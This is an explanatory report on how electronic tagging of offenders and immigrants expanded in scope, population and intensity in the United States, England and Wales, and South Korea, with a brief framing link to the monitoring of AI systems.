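# How electronic tagging of offenders expanded, and what that suggests about AI monitoring

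## What is electronic tagging, and what was it first meant to do?

Electronic tagging uses a worn device or a phone app to check a person's location or condition remotely, as a legal requirement. Officials usually call it electronic monitoring. Courts, prisons and immigration authorities use it to enforce curfews and drinking bans, to keep people out of particular places, and to keep track of people on bail or newly out of prison. Most devices are worn on the ankle. In England and Wales, 28,687 people had a monitoring device at the end of March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026).

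A tag produces a record that somebody then has to act on. It does not physically stop the wearer from doing anything. WNYC's *The Evolution Of Electronic Monitoring Devices* (2014) describes a case in Denver in which a man allegedly removed his tag and went on to kill the head of the state's prison system at the official's home. The police got the alert but took days to respond.

### From the order to the breach

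Tagging involves many organisations. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) describes the whole process in England and Wales, which starts when an authority makes an order. A court makes the order for someone on bail or serving a sentence in the community, a prison or the Parole Board for someone leaving custody, and the Home Office (the interior ministry) for someone on immigration bail. The order sets the conditions, such as curfew hours or the area the person must stay out of.

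Serco, a private contractor, then sends staff to fit the tag to the person's leg, using equipment from a second company, Allied Universal. Serco's target is to make two attempts on time in 95% of cases, and an attempt counts whether or not the person ends up with a tag. Serco met the target in February 2026, but after those two visits it had tagged only 62% of the people it went to see. Sometimes people are out or refuse the tag.

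Once the tag is on, it reports to a monitoring centre that Serco staffs around the clock. The system raises an alert when the data do not fit the wearer's conditions, for example when someone leaves home during a curfew. An alert may have an innocent cause. *Electronic Monitoring*, a 2005 article by Gable and Gable, twin brothers who worked on the first tags, lists several: a relative switching on a feature of the home telephone, a receiver failing to pick up the transmitter, a computer crash, or a staff member forgetting to enter an approved change of schedule.

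If the alert looks like a breach of the tag's conditions, Serco sends the details to the responsible officer. Its contract allows it 29 to 53 hours from the event to do this. Some people who spoke to the National Audit Office had expected it to be quicker.

The officer has a good deal of discretion. Gable and Gable doubt that an offender would be severely penalised for the first few missed appointments, because supervisors know that some relapse is almost inevitable. The most severe outcome is prison. The table, which draws on the National Audit Office's account, shows who makes each decision.

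| Group | Share of cases, March 2026 | Who requests the tag | Who responds to a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People released from prison | 37% | Prison or Parole Board | Probation | A talk about compliance, new conditions, a formal warning, recall to prison |
| People on court bail | 34% | Courts | Police | Bail on the same or new conditions, or custody |
| Immigration cases | 15% | Home Office | Home Office | New bail conditions, faster casework, detention for removal, arrest, prosecution |
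| People serving court sentences | 14% | Courts | Probation | A talk about compliance, new conditions, a formal warning, return to court |
| A few very high-risk people | Under 0.5% | Prison and Home Office | Probation, police and Home Office | As for prison leavers or immigration cases |

Nobody knows how often each of these outcomes happens. The National Audit Office could not find a figure for how many breaches lead to enforcement.

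### What each device records

The simplest device is the radio-frequency tag, which shows only whether the wearer is near a base unit at home. *Elective Affinities in the Engineering of Social Control* (Mainprize, 1996) describes how the American version worked. A bracelet sent out coded radio signals. A receiver on the home telephone line picked them up within a range of about 500 feet, stamped them with the time and stored them. The receiver later connected to the agency's computer, which compared the record with that person's curfew schedule. If the wearer went out, the system recorded the absence, but not where they were or what they were doing. The University of Leeds' *How does the technology work?* notes that radio-frequency tags need no charging while the order lasts.

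A GPS tag records the wearer's location continuously by satellite, which makes many more conditions enforceable. The ministry's statistics list exclusion zones, attendance at appointments, curfews, and "trail monitoring", a record of where the person goes. Wearers also have a legal duty to keep the tag charged. *Electronic tags*, the UK government's guide for wearers, tells them to charge the device for at least an hour every day and warns that a flat battery could count as a breach and could put them back in court or prison.

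A continuous record of someone's movements has many uses besides checking a curfew, and a radio-frequency tag could support almost none of them. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* notes that the police can obtain the record to confirm where a person was at a given time. EDRi's *Electronic monitoring using GPS tags*, a primer from a European digital rights network, also lists crime mapping, intelligence gathering and matching against CCTV and number-plate cameras.

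Alcohol tags measure drinking rather than location. The tag tests the wearer's sweat every 30 minutes. Once a day, at a set time, the wearer must come within 10 metres of a base station so that the tag can send its data. The tag must stay against the skin and must not go in the bath. Courts can use it to enforce a total drinking ban of up to 120 days.

Some monitoring involves no tag. Since November 2022 the Home Office has used "non-fitted devices" for immigration cases, which rely on periodic biometric checks, such as fingerprint scans. Phone check-in apps similarly prompt people to prove who they are, and can attach a location to the response. The app need not keep a record between check-ins, although a phone is capable of keeping one.

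GPS is now the most common type in England and Wales. At the end of March 2026 it covered 57% of the people on monitoring, against 31% for radio-frequency tags and 18% for alcohol tags. (Some people have two devices, so the shares add up to more than 100. The GPS figure also includes the non-fitted devices.)

### The Harvard experiment

Electronic tagging began as an idea for communicating with young delinquents. Its inventors, the twin brothers Ralph Kirkland and Robert Schwitzgebel, who later shortened their surname to Gable, studied psychology at Harvard in the 1960s. One of their teachers was B. F. Skinner, known for his work on operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour through its consequences, especially rewards. Robert Gable's *Looking back* (2011) traces the idea for tagging to the film *West Side Story*. Ralph thought that a warning about the gang fight might have saved the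 hero's life, and wondered about building a communication system for young delinquents. By 1964 he had a prototype, designed with an engineer, William Hurd.

Each participant carried a transceiver (a radio that both sends and receives) and a battery pack, each about 15 centimetres long and weighing about a kilogram. As he walked around, the transceiver triggered repeater stations, which sent a location code to the laboratory, where a lighted screen showed a map. Coverage typically extended about five blocks from the participant's home. The first laboratory was in a church basement in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the antenna on the steeple. Some of the later equipment was military surplus for tracking missiles, and it had a "Destroy" button that the experimenters had disabled but participants enjoyed pressing.

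The brothers paid the young people by the hour for taped interviews, and gave bonuses for things like going to class or work and staying sober. They made the bonuses unpredictable because conditioning theory held that irregular rewards motivate better than regular ones. Gable and Gable explain that someone might get $5 for being "only" 45 minutes late to an interview, nothing for arriving five minutes early, and a pair of baseball tickets for being ten minutes late but talking well. One participant rode to his job at a petrol station in a donated limousine for two days.

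Participants could quit without legal consequences, and about half returned the equipment after five days. Two people continued for several weeks, and one for five months.

This evidence is weak because there were few volunteers, Gable mentions no comparison group, and he was writing about his own project more than forty years later. Mainprize concludes that the experiment showed that remote monitoring was possible, but not that it had any clear therapeutic value.

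Hardly anyone wanted it at the time, either. The journal *Federal Probation* returned a manuscript with a note that read, in part, "We don't want material of this type in our office." The same journal published Gable and Gable's article in 2005. When Robert wrote for *Psychology Today* in 1969 about a belt that exchanged signals with its wearer by touch, the editor titled the piece "Belt from Big Brother".

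### Judge Love's ankle tag

Modern tagging dates from 1983, when Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, wanted a way to keep someone out of jail and persuaded a computer salesman, Michael Goss, to develop a system. A transmitter the size of a cigarette packet, strapped to the ankle, sent a radio signal every 60 seconds to a receiver on the telephone line, which passed it on to a mainframe computer. Love used it to enforce a home curfew on three offenders, according to Gable in 2011, or five, according to an earlier count by Gable and Gable. By 1987, programmes had reportedly begun in 21 states.

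Nearly everything about the relationship between the people monitoring and the people being monitored had changed. The Harvard volunteers could quit, while Love's offenders were under sentence. The brothers wanted to know when someone had arrived at a class or a job so they could reward him. Love's system could detect only whether someone was at home, which was useful mainly for catching violations. Mainprize also stresses that the new equipment sent signals only one way, whereas Schwitzgebel wanted two-way communication between a therapist and a client and believed that one-way monitoring would not be therapeutic.

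During the 1970s, American prison and probation services lost faith in rehabilitation, and tougher sentencing then overcrowded the prisons. Digital telephone networks and cheaper microprocessors made home monitoring practical. Home curfew tags offered the authorities a way to relieve overcrowding, whereas the Harvard system, as Mainprize points out, had not addressed any crisis they faced.

Love was trying to keep people out of jail, and an offender might reasonably prefer that to a reward such as baseball tickets, so it would be unfair to say that he made a humane device cruel.

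Robert Gable still disliked the result. In 2011 he regretted that so much of tagging had "turned homes into prisons", and in 2014 he told WNYC that the technology had "gone to punishment". Speaking to Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation, in 2018, he proposed to "turn the corrections system into a Las Vegas", where smartphones would deliver surprise rewards such as a pizza coupon for reaching court on time.

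His overall view was more balanced than the quotations suggest. He thought the original experiment had probably failed because the technology was premature and because it relied almost entirely on rewards. He wrote that incentives work when combined with some threat of sanctions. He also told Wisconsin Watch that a successful system is one offenders want to stay on. His own project would have had trouble meeting that standard, since half its volunteers had left after five days.

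### How a monitoring system grows

Monitoring can expand in scope, population or intensity, and these do not always increase together. Scope is the set of purposes for which authorities use a monitoring tool. Population is the number and kinds of people they monitor. Intensity is how much they record about each person, for how long, and under how many rules. If authorities replace a man's radio-frequency tag with a GPS tag but leave his curfew the same, intensity increases while scope and population do not change. If they start putting the old radio-frequency tags on people awaiting trial, scope and population increase, but they learn nothing more about the people who were already tagged.

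The number of people on tags is harder to measure than it sounds. The figure of 28,687 is a snapshot of a single day. There were 19,676 new orders in England and Wales in the first three months of 2026 alone, so far more people are tagged over a year than on any given day, although one person can have several orders. The National Audit Office notes that the snapshot also includes some people whose devices had been disconnected for two weeks or more. The ministry has also changed its definition of a tagged person, so its current figures are not comparable with those it published before June 2025.

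Function creep is the spread of a system to uses beyond its original purpose, without a proper decision to allow them. It differs from open expansion, as when a parliament debates a new use for tags and votes for it. Scholars used the phrase for years without examining it, until Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

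In this definition, the "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is "transformative" because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and "imperceptibly" so because it looks like a little more of the same. It is "contestable" because people could reasonably object to it. Koops argues in a working version of the paper that function creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change transforms the system and needs discussion. Even a terrible law may therefore not be function creep if it was openly debated.

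Denmark's police DNA database shows the difference between creep and an open decision to expand surveillance. According to *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017), parliament set up the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes such as homicide and sexual assault. Burglary had not come up in six years of debate, and the police were not allowed to register burglars. But the law did let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. Police on the island of Bornholm began collecting cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars left behind, and other districts copied them. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered everything else in the database. After these years of creep, parliament openly decided in 2005 to let the police register burglars.

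*Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026), a study of background checks, uses "function creep" more loosely than Koops does, to mean the unintended use of data for another purpose. Under Koops's definition, the move from Harvard to Albuquerque probably does not qualify, because Goss developed a separate system and a judge imposed it as an explicit sentence. This is so even though Gable and Gable write that monitoring "migrated" into programmes built on sanctions, which sounds like creep.

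Net-widening means applying a sanction meant to replace prison to people who would not have gone to prison. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described the pattern in *The Punitive City* (1979), four years before Love's scheme. He argued that the state was intervening more through hostels, community service and projects to divert young people from the courts, although reformers had promoted them all as ways for it to intervene less. He called it "thinning the mesh" when a new programme added to what the system already did to people, and "widening the net" when it drew in people the system would otherwise have left alone.

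Cohen's figures were rough, and he admitted that the exact proportions were hard to estimate. One English study suggested that only half of the offenders on community service orders would otherwise have gone into custody. A survey of eleven Californian diversion projects found that 51% of clients had left the system, while the rest went through more of it than they would have without the project. Cohen's explanation was that the more benign a programme looks, the more people officials will put on it. A judge who is reluctant either to lock a boy up or to let him go with nothing will welcome something in between.

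AI monitoring means the records and checks that companies and governments keep on AI systems, their users and the computers the systems run on, in order to prevent harm. Like tagging, it begins with purposes that are easy to support. Decades of tagging provide evidence of how the uses of such a tool can change after it is introduced, and of what restrains them. Software may change more easily than an ankle tag. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is normal for them.

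## How did tagging reach new offences and new groups of people?

Authorities in the United States, England and Wales, and South Korea now tag many more kinds of people than they did at the start. They mostly added new groups through laws or announced programmes, but the number of people tagged within each group sometimes rose without anyone deciding that it should.

### The American count

National surveys cover prisons, jails, probation and parole, but no American authority counts the people on tags, so for years the best estimate came from the companies that sold the equipment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Use of Electronic Offender Tracking Devices Expands Sharply* (2016) drew on a survey of the 11 firms known to make, sell or run GPS and radio-frequency devices in the country. The seven that replied held an estimated 96% of the market. By this count, the criminal justice system was tagging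 more than 125,000 people in October 2015, up from about 53,000 in 2005.

For *People on Electronic Monitoring* (2024), Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler asked for figures from all 50 states, about 800 counties, and the federal courts and prisons. They work for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that campaigns against mass imprisonment. They took immigration numbers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which handles deportations. Their sample included every urban county in the large metropolitan areas and, elsewhere, mostly a random fifth of counties, grouped by region and by how urban they were. Six states did not reply, and 57% of the randomly chosen counties did, so the researchers filled the gaps by scaling up the answers from similar places.

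An estimated 254,700 adults were on electronic monitoring in 2021, 150,700 in the criminal system and 103,900 under ICE. The sampling error is fairly large, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 220,000 to 289,000 for the total.

That total is nearly five times the 2005 figure, but immigration cases account for about half of the increase. The 2005 figure included only about 1,300 people monitored by ICE. The number of people monitored in the criminal system nearly tripled, from about 53,000 to 150,700.

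The comparison also combines two methods, since the 2005 figure comes from the companies and the 2021 figure from the agencies. For 2015, the companies' count was over 125,000 and the agencies' was 109,100. The difference is within the sampling error, but one would expect the agencies' count to be higher, because it should include small local firms and newer devices that the company survey missed. If company counts are generally higher, the criminal system has grown somewhat faster since 2005 than the combined figures suggest.

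The estimate leaves out children. It can also miss people in counties that send them directly to a private company and hold no data of their own.

Nobody seems to have repeated Vera's count. Sawyer (2026) updated the series for the Prison Policy Initiative, another research group, but still used the Vera figures for the criminal system and added newer data only for immigration, so the American criminal justice figure is more than five years old. Immigration numbers vary much more. Zhang and colleagues put them at 360,000 by the end of 2022, while Morrissey (2025), in *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up for Immigration*, gives just over 182,000 for August 2025.

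The number of people on monitoring in the criminal system rose by 13% in the four years to June 2019 and by 23% in the next two. The pandemic explains part of the faster growth. Local officials told Zhang and colleagues that hearings were delayed, so judges put more people awaiting trial on tags. Even where the courts ran normally, public health orders required officials to keep jail numbers low, and judges often chose tagging instead of jail.

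Tagging also spread unevenly from place to place, evidently in large part because of local policy. In Los Angeles, the number of people tagged before trial rose from 24 in 2015 to 1,284 in 2021. New York City set up a similar programme in 2020 with 50 devices and used it for five people in two years. State and local agencies in the Midwest were tagging 65 of every 100,000 residents in 2021, compared with 34 in the West, although the two regions had locked people up at very similar rates in 2019.

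In Virginia, monitoring spread to the people officials considered least dangerous. The state's corrections department had two people on a phone app called ShadowTrack in 2018, nearly 5,000 in 2020 and 11,000 cases in 2022. The app checks the user's face or voice, asks about matters such as recent drug use, and sends the answers to staff without a meeting. Over roughly the same period, the number of people on the department's GPS ankle tags grew only from about 500 to 700. Some users may well prefer an app to a trip to the probation office, but the department could not have put thousands of low-risk people on ankle tags so quickly.

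### England and Wales since 1999

Curfew tags began in England and Wales in 1999, and GPS tags followed nationally in November 2018. By January 2021 about 13,400 people were tagged. That month HM Prison and Probation Service, which runs the system, launched a programme to expand it, and in September the government committed to a target of 25,000 people by 2025. The government was aiming to tag a set number of people as well as to use tags for particular purposes.

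The table lists the main groups that joined, using dates from the National Audit Office and the Ministry of Justice.

| Start | New group |
|---|---|
| October 2020 in Wales, March 2021 in England | People serving community sentences for drink-related crime |
| April 2021 | Burglars, thieves and similar offenders released after a sentence of a year or more |
| August 2021 | Immigration cases in England |
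| November 2021 in Wales, June 2022 in England | Prison leavers whose offending is linked to alcohol |
| August 2022 | Prison leavers already under supervision, when probation staff add a tag to their conditions (pilot) |
| August 2023 | Prison leavers at risk of committing domestic abuse, first in the Midlands |
| July 2025 | People under domestic abuse protection orders |

The scheme for burglars and thieves began as a pilot and later covered 19 police force areas. It includes a mapping tool that lets the police compare wearers' movements with the locations of crimes, so tags now help to investigate new offences as well as enforce the conditions of release. This can also help wearers, because the police can rule suspects out. The National Audit Office cites an estimate that the scheme led to 16,000 fewer arrests for this reason. Domestic abuse protection orders cover alleged perpetrators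 as well as proven ones, so a court can tag someone who has not been convicted, as it already could with people on bail.

The usual measure of growth compares the 13,400 people counted as tagged in January 2021 with the 28,700 counted in March 2026, slightly more than double. The Ministry of Justice changed its definition between those dates. It previously counted anyone with equipment assigned to at least one order, even if nobody had installed it. The new definition, given in its *Electronic Monitoring MI Publication, England and Wales* (2025), counts a person only after a successful visit and a confirmed installation, and only if the system holds enough equipment details to monitor at least one requirement. This stricter test would, by itself, make the growth look smaller than it was.

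The change of contractor did more damage to the figures. Serco took over from Capita in May 2024, and the two companies' databases had no common identifier for people. The Ministry of Justice suspended its regular statistics and matched records by name and date of birth. It counted 23,977 people on 2 June 2025. Its later series, *Electronic monitoring caseload*, begins with 25,533 on 30 June. A rise of 1,556 in four weeks is hard to believe when the next three months added only 581, so some of it probably comes from how people were counted.

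Even under the old definition, the number of people tagged rose 17%, from 17,826 in June 2023 to 20,893 in June 2024, according to the *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales*.

The count then fell in June 2026, mainly because officials tidied the records. They closed expired orders that were still open on the supplier's database, and removed expired cases in which the device had sent nothing for more than 14 days, as Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) explains. This left 27,847 people at the end of June, 3% fewer than in March. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* gives the same figure and calculates growth of more than 2,300 over the year. That calculation compares a cleaned figure with an uncleaned one, so the true rise was probably larger. (The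 ministry has since revised the June figure slightly, to 27,861.)

Here are the ministry's figures for each group, including the most recent.

| Group | June 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Share, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released from prison | 9,423 | 10,601 | 10,290 | 37% |
| Court bail | 8,392 | 9,674 | 9,060 | 33% |
| Immigration | 4,163 | 4,392 | 4,041 | 15% |
| Court sentences | 3,455 | 3,922 | 4,003 | 15% |
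| Very high-risk people | 100 | 98 | 102 | Under 0.5% |
| Total | 25,533 | 28,687 | 27,496 | |

These totals exclude people who should have a tag but never got one. In March 2026 officials were reviewing about 8,900 cases with an active order and no tag, some of which were errors in the records.

### A tag by default for people leaving prison

The Sentencing Act 2026, which became law in January, is the largest expansion of tagging so far. Its purpose is to relieve overcrowded prisons by managing more offenders in the community. Since March, courts have had to presume that they will suspend a sentence of a year or less. They can also suspend sentences of up to three years and use tags more freely on bail.

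The biggest change affects people leaving prison. From 1 October 2026, most people serving ordinary fixed-length sentences generally come out after a third of the term, instead of 40% or 50%. Those serving such sentences for more serious violent or sexual offences generally come out after half instead of two-thirds, with some exclusions.

When the government introduced the Bill in September 2025, the Ministry of Justice promised in *Tens of thousands more to be tagged under biggest ever expansion* that any offender leaving prison would be tagged unless probation staff decided against it. Officials had previously needed a reason to add a tag, except in schemes that already made one compulsory, but under this presumption they need a reason to leave it off. Such reasons include homelessness and, according to the Ministry's *Sentencing Bill progression measures factsheet*, a likelihood that the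 tag would increase risk.

The tag generally stays on until the person would have left prison under the old rules, according to *Sentencing Act 2026* (Julius, 2026), written for Clinks, a charity that supports voluntary groups working in criminal justice. Someone who would have served 40% of a three-year sentence now leaves after 12 months instead of about 14 and a half, and wears a tag for the 73 days in between. The presumption does not apply to anyone who would wear the tag for less than 30 days, which exempts people who would have served 40% of a sentence shorter than about 15 months.

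In September 2025 the ministry estimated that the changes would lead to up to 22,000 more people being tagged each year from 2027, including about 13,000 prison leavers, 8,000 people on court bail and 1,000 people on community orders. The estimate predates many of the details of the changes and is very uncertain. It also counts everyone tagged over a year, and many of them will wear a tag only briefly. If each of the 13,000 prison leavers wore one for 73 days, they would add only about 2,600 to the number of people on tags on a typical day.

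The government narrowed the scheme before it started. In *Early release and the progression model*, Neilson of the Howard League, a penal reform charity, describes how the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, delayed the September launch by a month and excluded people convicted of rape and serious child sexual offences from earlier release. The government then excluded people convicted of unlawful killing, which includes manslaughter and causing death by dangerous driving. Neilson cites a ministry estimate that 4,500 people already in prison will be released in ten batches by June 2027, and that the new exclusions make 1,400 others ineligible.

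Because the presumption of tagging comes with earlier release, offenders excluded from earlier release appear to fall outside it, although probation officers can still decide to tag them individually. This is odd, because the public would probably most want tags on the people convicted of the gravest crimes, who are not tagged by default.

The presumption also replaces home detention curfew, an older scheme that let prisoners out early on a tag. Prisons released 17,482 people under that scheme between June 2024 and October 2025, and new releases under it stopped after 2 September 2026. The number of tagged prison leavers fell by about 500 that month, which may only reflect the gap between one scheme ending and the next beginning.

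Tagging gained new uses as it reached new groups of people. Earlier exclusion zones kept people out of particular places. Julius notes that probation officers can now order someone to stay inside a particular area and can use GPS to check that they do.

### South Korea's lengthening list

South Korea's National Assembly listed the eligible offences in statute and then kept adding to the list. It passed its first tagging Act in 2007, for certain sexual offenders, and tagging began in September 2008. An amendment in 2009 added people who had kidnapped children, and another in 2010 added murderers. The 2010 amendment also let courts tag some sexual offenders convicted before the scheme existed. An amendment passed in 2012 added robbery and took effect in 2014.

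In a larger change, an amendment that took effect in August 2020 let the authorities tag people released on parole whatever their crime, and let courts tag defendants on bail. Until then the Act had covered only listed offences. Legislators added stalking in 2023, and since January 2024 courts have been able to tag stalking suspects before any conviction. The Act's title originally referred to specific sexual offenders, then from 2009 to specific offenders, and since 2020 it has mentioned only the electronic devices.

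In 2007, few people would have expected a law about sexual offenders to be extended to fraudsters on parole. But the extension does not meet Koops's definition of function creep, because legislators had to name each new group and vote. The original list did little to stop later parliaments from adding to it, though it did mean they had to do so in public.

### Growth with and without a decision

Korea's legislature openly decided on all the extensions there. In England, legislation made immigration tags possible in 2021, and Parliament passed the Sentencing Act. But ministers and officials used powers they already had to set up the schemes for burglars, thieves and domestic abusers leaving prison, starting in a few areas and then expanding. Parliament had less of a role in these schemes, but the government announced them and set a public target for the number of people on tags, so anyone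 who objected could say so.

Ministers announced the presumption to tag prison leavers on the day they introduced the Bill, and used it to argue for the legislation. Yet the Prison Reform Trust's *The Sentencing Act* points out that the Act does not contain the details of the changes to supervision after release, which the charity expected to come through policy. A later government could probably widen or narrow much of the tagging scheme without another vote, because the rest of the supervision rules also depend on policy.

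Tagging of defendants on court bail in England and Wales grew with much less deliberate planning. The number tagged rose 15%, from 8,392 in June 2025 to 9,682 in February 2026. The change in bail law took effect in March, so it cannot explain this rise. The general push to use more tags may have contributed, and so may the queue for trials, which the National Audit Office gives as one reason to expect further growth. If judges tag the same number of defendants each month but trials take longer to come round, more people will be on tags at any one time, even if nobody decides that there should be. Since March the number has fallen, to 9,060 in September, partly because of the data clean-up.

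Much of the American growth was similar. Thousands of judges and local officials made separate choices, many of them under pressure from the pandemic. No national body was counting the total, so none could have approved or refused it. Tagging more defendants to supervise them before trial is the same activity on a larger scale, and therefore not function creep in Koops's sense, but no legislature considered the growth.

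In 2015, when almost nobody was using Virginia's check-in app, the state signed a contract that provided for monitoring more than 16,000 people. This weakens the case for calling the app an example of creep, although it looks like a better candidate because it grew from a minor tool into a routine way to supervise thousands.

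## How did monitoring become stricter for the people tagged?

Judge Love's 1983 tag could only show whether an offender was at home. An ankle monitor from ICE, the American immigration agency, records the wearer's movements day and night. It also comes with a restricted area, appointments with a case manager and often no fixed end date. Monitoring tightened unevenly, though. ICE moved towards a lighter form for several years before reversing course.

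### What the devices check

England and Wales began rolling out GPS tags in November 2018, almost twenty years after radio-frequency curfew tags, which they now outnumber. The change matters most when wearers are free to go out, because a GPS tag records their whole route even if no condition applies to it.

Other devices check the wearer's body. Alcohol tags test sweat, and ICE uses voice and face recognition. The table lists ICE's four technologies. The costs and numbers for mid-2025 come from *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants*, in the researcher Kocher's newsletter.

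| Technology | What it checks | Cost per person per day | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone reporting | The person's voice, at scheduled calls | $0.18 | About 1,200 |
| SmartLINK phone app | Face and location, at check-ins | $0.96 | About 154,000 |
| GPS ankle monitor | Location, continuously | $2.74 | About 24,600 |
| VeriWatch, a GPS wrist device | Location, continuously | $4.50 | About 2,750 |

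The app is lighter than an ankle monitor, but people still have to organise their days around it. Kocher describes demands for selfies at random times, and quotes a Venezuelan asylum seeker who said people using it were "always scared to be without their phone".

Authorities can also combine devices. In late 2023 ICE had 1,280 people on GPS and SmartLINK at once, according to TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes immigration enforcement data. In the criminal system, Albert and Delano's *The World is a Prison* describes a promotional video for an ankle monitor called LOC8. The video advertised a real-time assessment of the wearer's risk, which would combine location with data on curfews, treatment, work schedules and drug tests for officers. This shows what the company thought agencies would want to buy, but an advertisement is poor evidence of what agencies do.

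### Rules and fees

People wearing the same device can live very differently depending on the rules that come with it. In *Electronic Prisons*, Weisburd, Bhadha and colleagues (2021) studied the rules that American agencies write for people on GPS ankle monitors before trial, on probation and on parole. They gathered records from 44 states and Washington, D.C. (Justice Roundtable, *New report on the problems with GPS monitoring*, 2021). Weisburd's *Punitive Surveillance* (2022), a law review article that draws on this research, puts the number of policies at almost 250.

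The policies limited, and sometimes removed, people's rights of speech, movement and assembly. An essay in Inquest, a magazine critical of mass imprisonment, describes such rules in practice. Most people on ankle monitors need permission to take a child to school, buy groceries or go to church. In most places they must charge the device for several hours a day. They also face dozens of rules about where and with whom they live, which jobs they take, how they get medical care and whom they see. Agencies store the location data and regularly share it with courts, prosecutors and police.

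These are written rules, and officers can decide how strictly to apply them. A study of policies from one period also can't show how fast the rules multiplied. People on probation and parole had long lists of conditions before tagging existed, so some of these dozens of rules would probably apply to them even without a tag. But the tag makes many of the rules much easier to enforce. A probation officer in 1980 had little chance of finding out that someone had stopped at a friend's house on the way home from work.

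Weisburd told GW Today, in *Study Finds Issues with Electronic Ankle Monitors Used as Alternative to Incarceration*, that electronic surveillance is "an alternative form of jail and prison". A study of written rules can't support a claim that strong. Someone who needs permission to go to the laundromat is badly restricted, but they still sleep at home and can often keep a job, and many prisoners would much rather be in their position.

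Many wearers also have to pay for their monitoring, whereas the Gable brothers paid their volunteers by the hour at Harvard in the 1960s. George Washington University's *New Study Casts Doubt on Electronic Ankle Monitors as Alternative to Incarceration* puts the yearly cost at between $2,800 and $5,000, including monitoring fees, court costs, and the phone and internet service people need to stay in touch with their supervisors. In 2019 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that states and cities were increasingly passing the costs of monitoring on to defendants. The federal government covers the cost for immigrants monitored by ICE.

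### Monitoring without an end date

Some tags have a fixed time limit, such as England's alcohol tags for people serving community sentences and most of its new tags for prison leavers. But Wisconsin can impose lifetime GPS tracking on some people convicted of sexual offences.

ICE can monitor people for as long as their immigration cases last, which is often years. In August 2025, people in the programme had been monitored for more than 700 days on average, according to TRAC's analysis, which Morrissey reported with a warning that ICE's data may contain errors. The average covers everyone in the programme, most of whom were using the app.

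The Amica Center, a legal services group that opposes the programme, found in its report for 2024 that the average time in the programme had increased while enrolment fell from its 2022 record. At some field offices the average exceeded two years. It could have risen without any change in policy, because when an agency enrols fewer newcomers, the people who remain have, on average, been there longer. Tracking how long people who joined in the same month stayed would give better evidence, but ICE has not released records on individuals.

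Lawyers in the San Francisco area say ICE now requires people to stay on the devices for longer, according to *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring* (Daly, 2026). One wearer Daly describes, a 21-year-old mother with no criminal record, had worn an ankle monitor for almost two years.

### From ankle monitors to the app and back

ICE began piloting its main supervision programme, the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program, in 2004. The first sites had 200 people, according to the Amica Center's *ATD Attorney Guide* (2024). The programme is one of the schemes ICE calls "Alternatives to Detention". A private contractor, BI Incorporated, runs the programme. BI began in the 1970s by selling a device for monitoring cattle.

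Only a minority of immigrants with open cases have ever been in these schemes. TRAC's *ICE Alternatives to Detention Programs* reports that ICE manages the cases of over three million people outside detention, and most of them may have to check in only about once a year. Joining the programme therefore greatly increases supervision, even for someone who only has to use the app.

The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring* reports that ICE was increasingly relying on ankle monitors by 2015. The SmartLINK app, introduced in 2018, required no ankle device and cost about a third as much, so ICE could add people quickly. Enrolment peaked at about 375,000 in late 2022, with nearly 300,000 people on the app. Monitoring became lighter for the typical participant while the number of people monitored grew enormously.

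ICE's figures for ankle monitors in 2022 are unreliable. Using the official data of the time, The Nation reported that nearly 41,000 people were wearing one that September, and the published count later reached almost 60,000. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, then told Kocher that ICE had been miscalculating for months and that the true number was closer to 8,000. It never corrected the data for those months.

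ICE began returning to ankle monitors under President Biden. The number of people wearing one rose from about 4,000 in June 2023 to 17,796 in March 2024, while use of the app fell, according to TRAC's *ICE Increases Use of GPS Monitoring for Immigrants in Alternatives to Detention* (2024). The Trump administration then expanded the use of ankle monitors much further.

On 9 June 2025 Dawnisha Helland, an acting assistant director at ICE, sent staff a memo about people in the programme who came to report and were not being arrested. Staff were to move them to GPS ankle monitors "whenever possible" and make them report more often. Pregnant women were to wear wrist devices instead. The Washington Post revealed the memo in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*. The report describes about 50 migrants waiting for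 devices at an office in Virginia, where a lawyer heard an official tell them that everybody had to "either wear hardware or be detained".

The memo also tightened other conditions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*, which summarises a legal complaint against the memo. People with a final deportation order had to replace virtual check-ins with in-person visits. Staff could no longer release people from detention under two common kinds of order without some monitoring technology.

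The table shows the effect. *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026) gives the July 2026 count, and TRAC's *ICE Detention Is Down from Its Early-2026 Peak* (2026) gives the 2026 enrolment figures. The February count of ankle monitors comes from Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University.

| Date | On ankle monitors | Enrolled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
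| March 2024 | 17,796 | 184,038 | 10% |
| July 2025 | About 24,000 | About 183,000 | 13% |
| February 2026 | About 42,000 | 179,991 | 23% |
| July 2026 | 53,192 | 180,701 (April) | About 29% |

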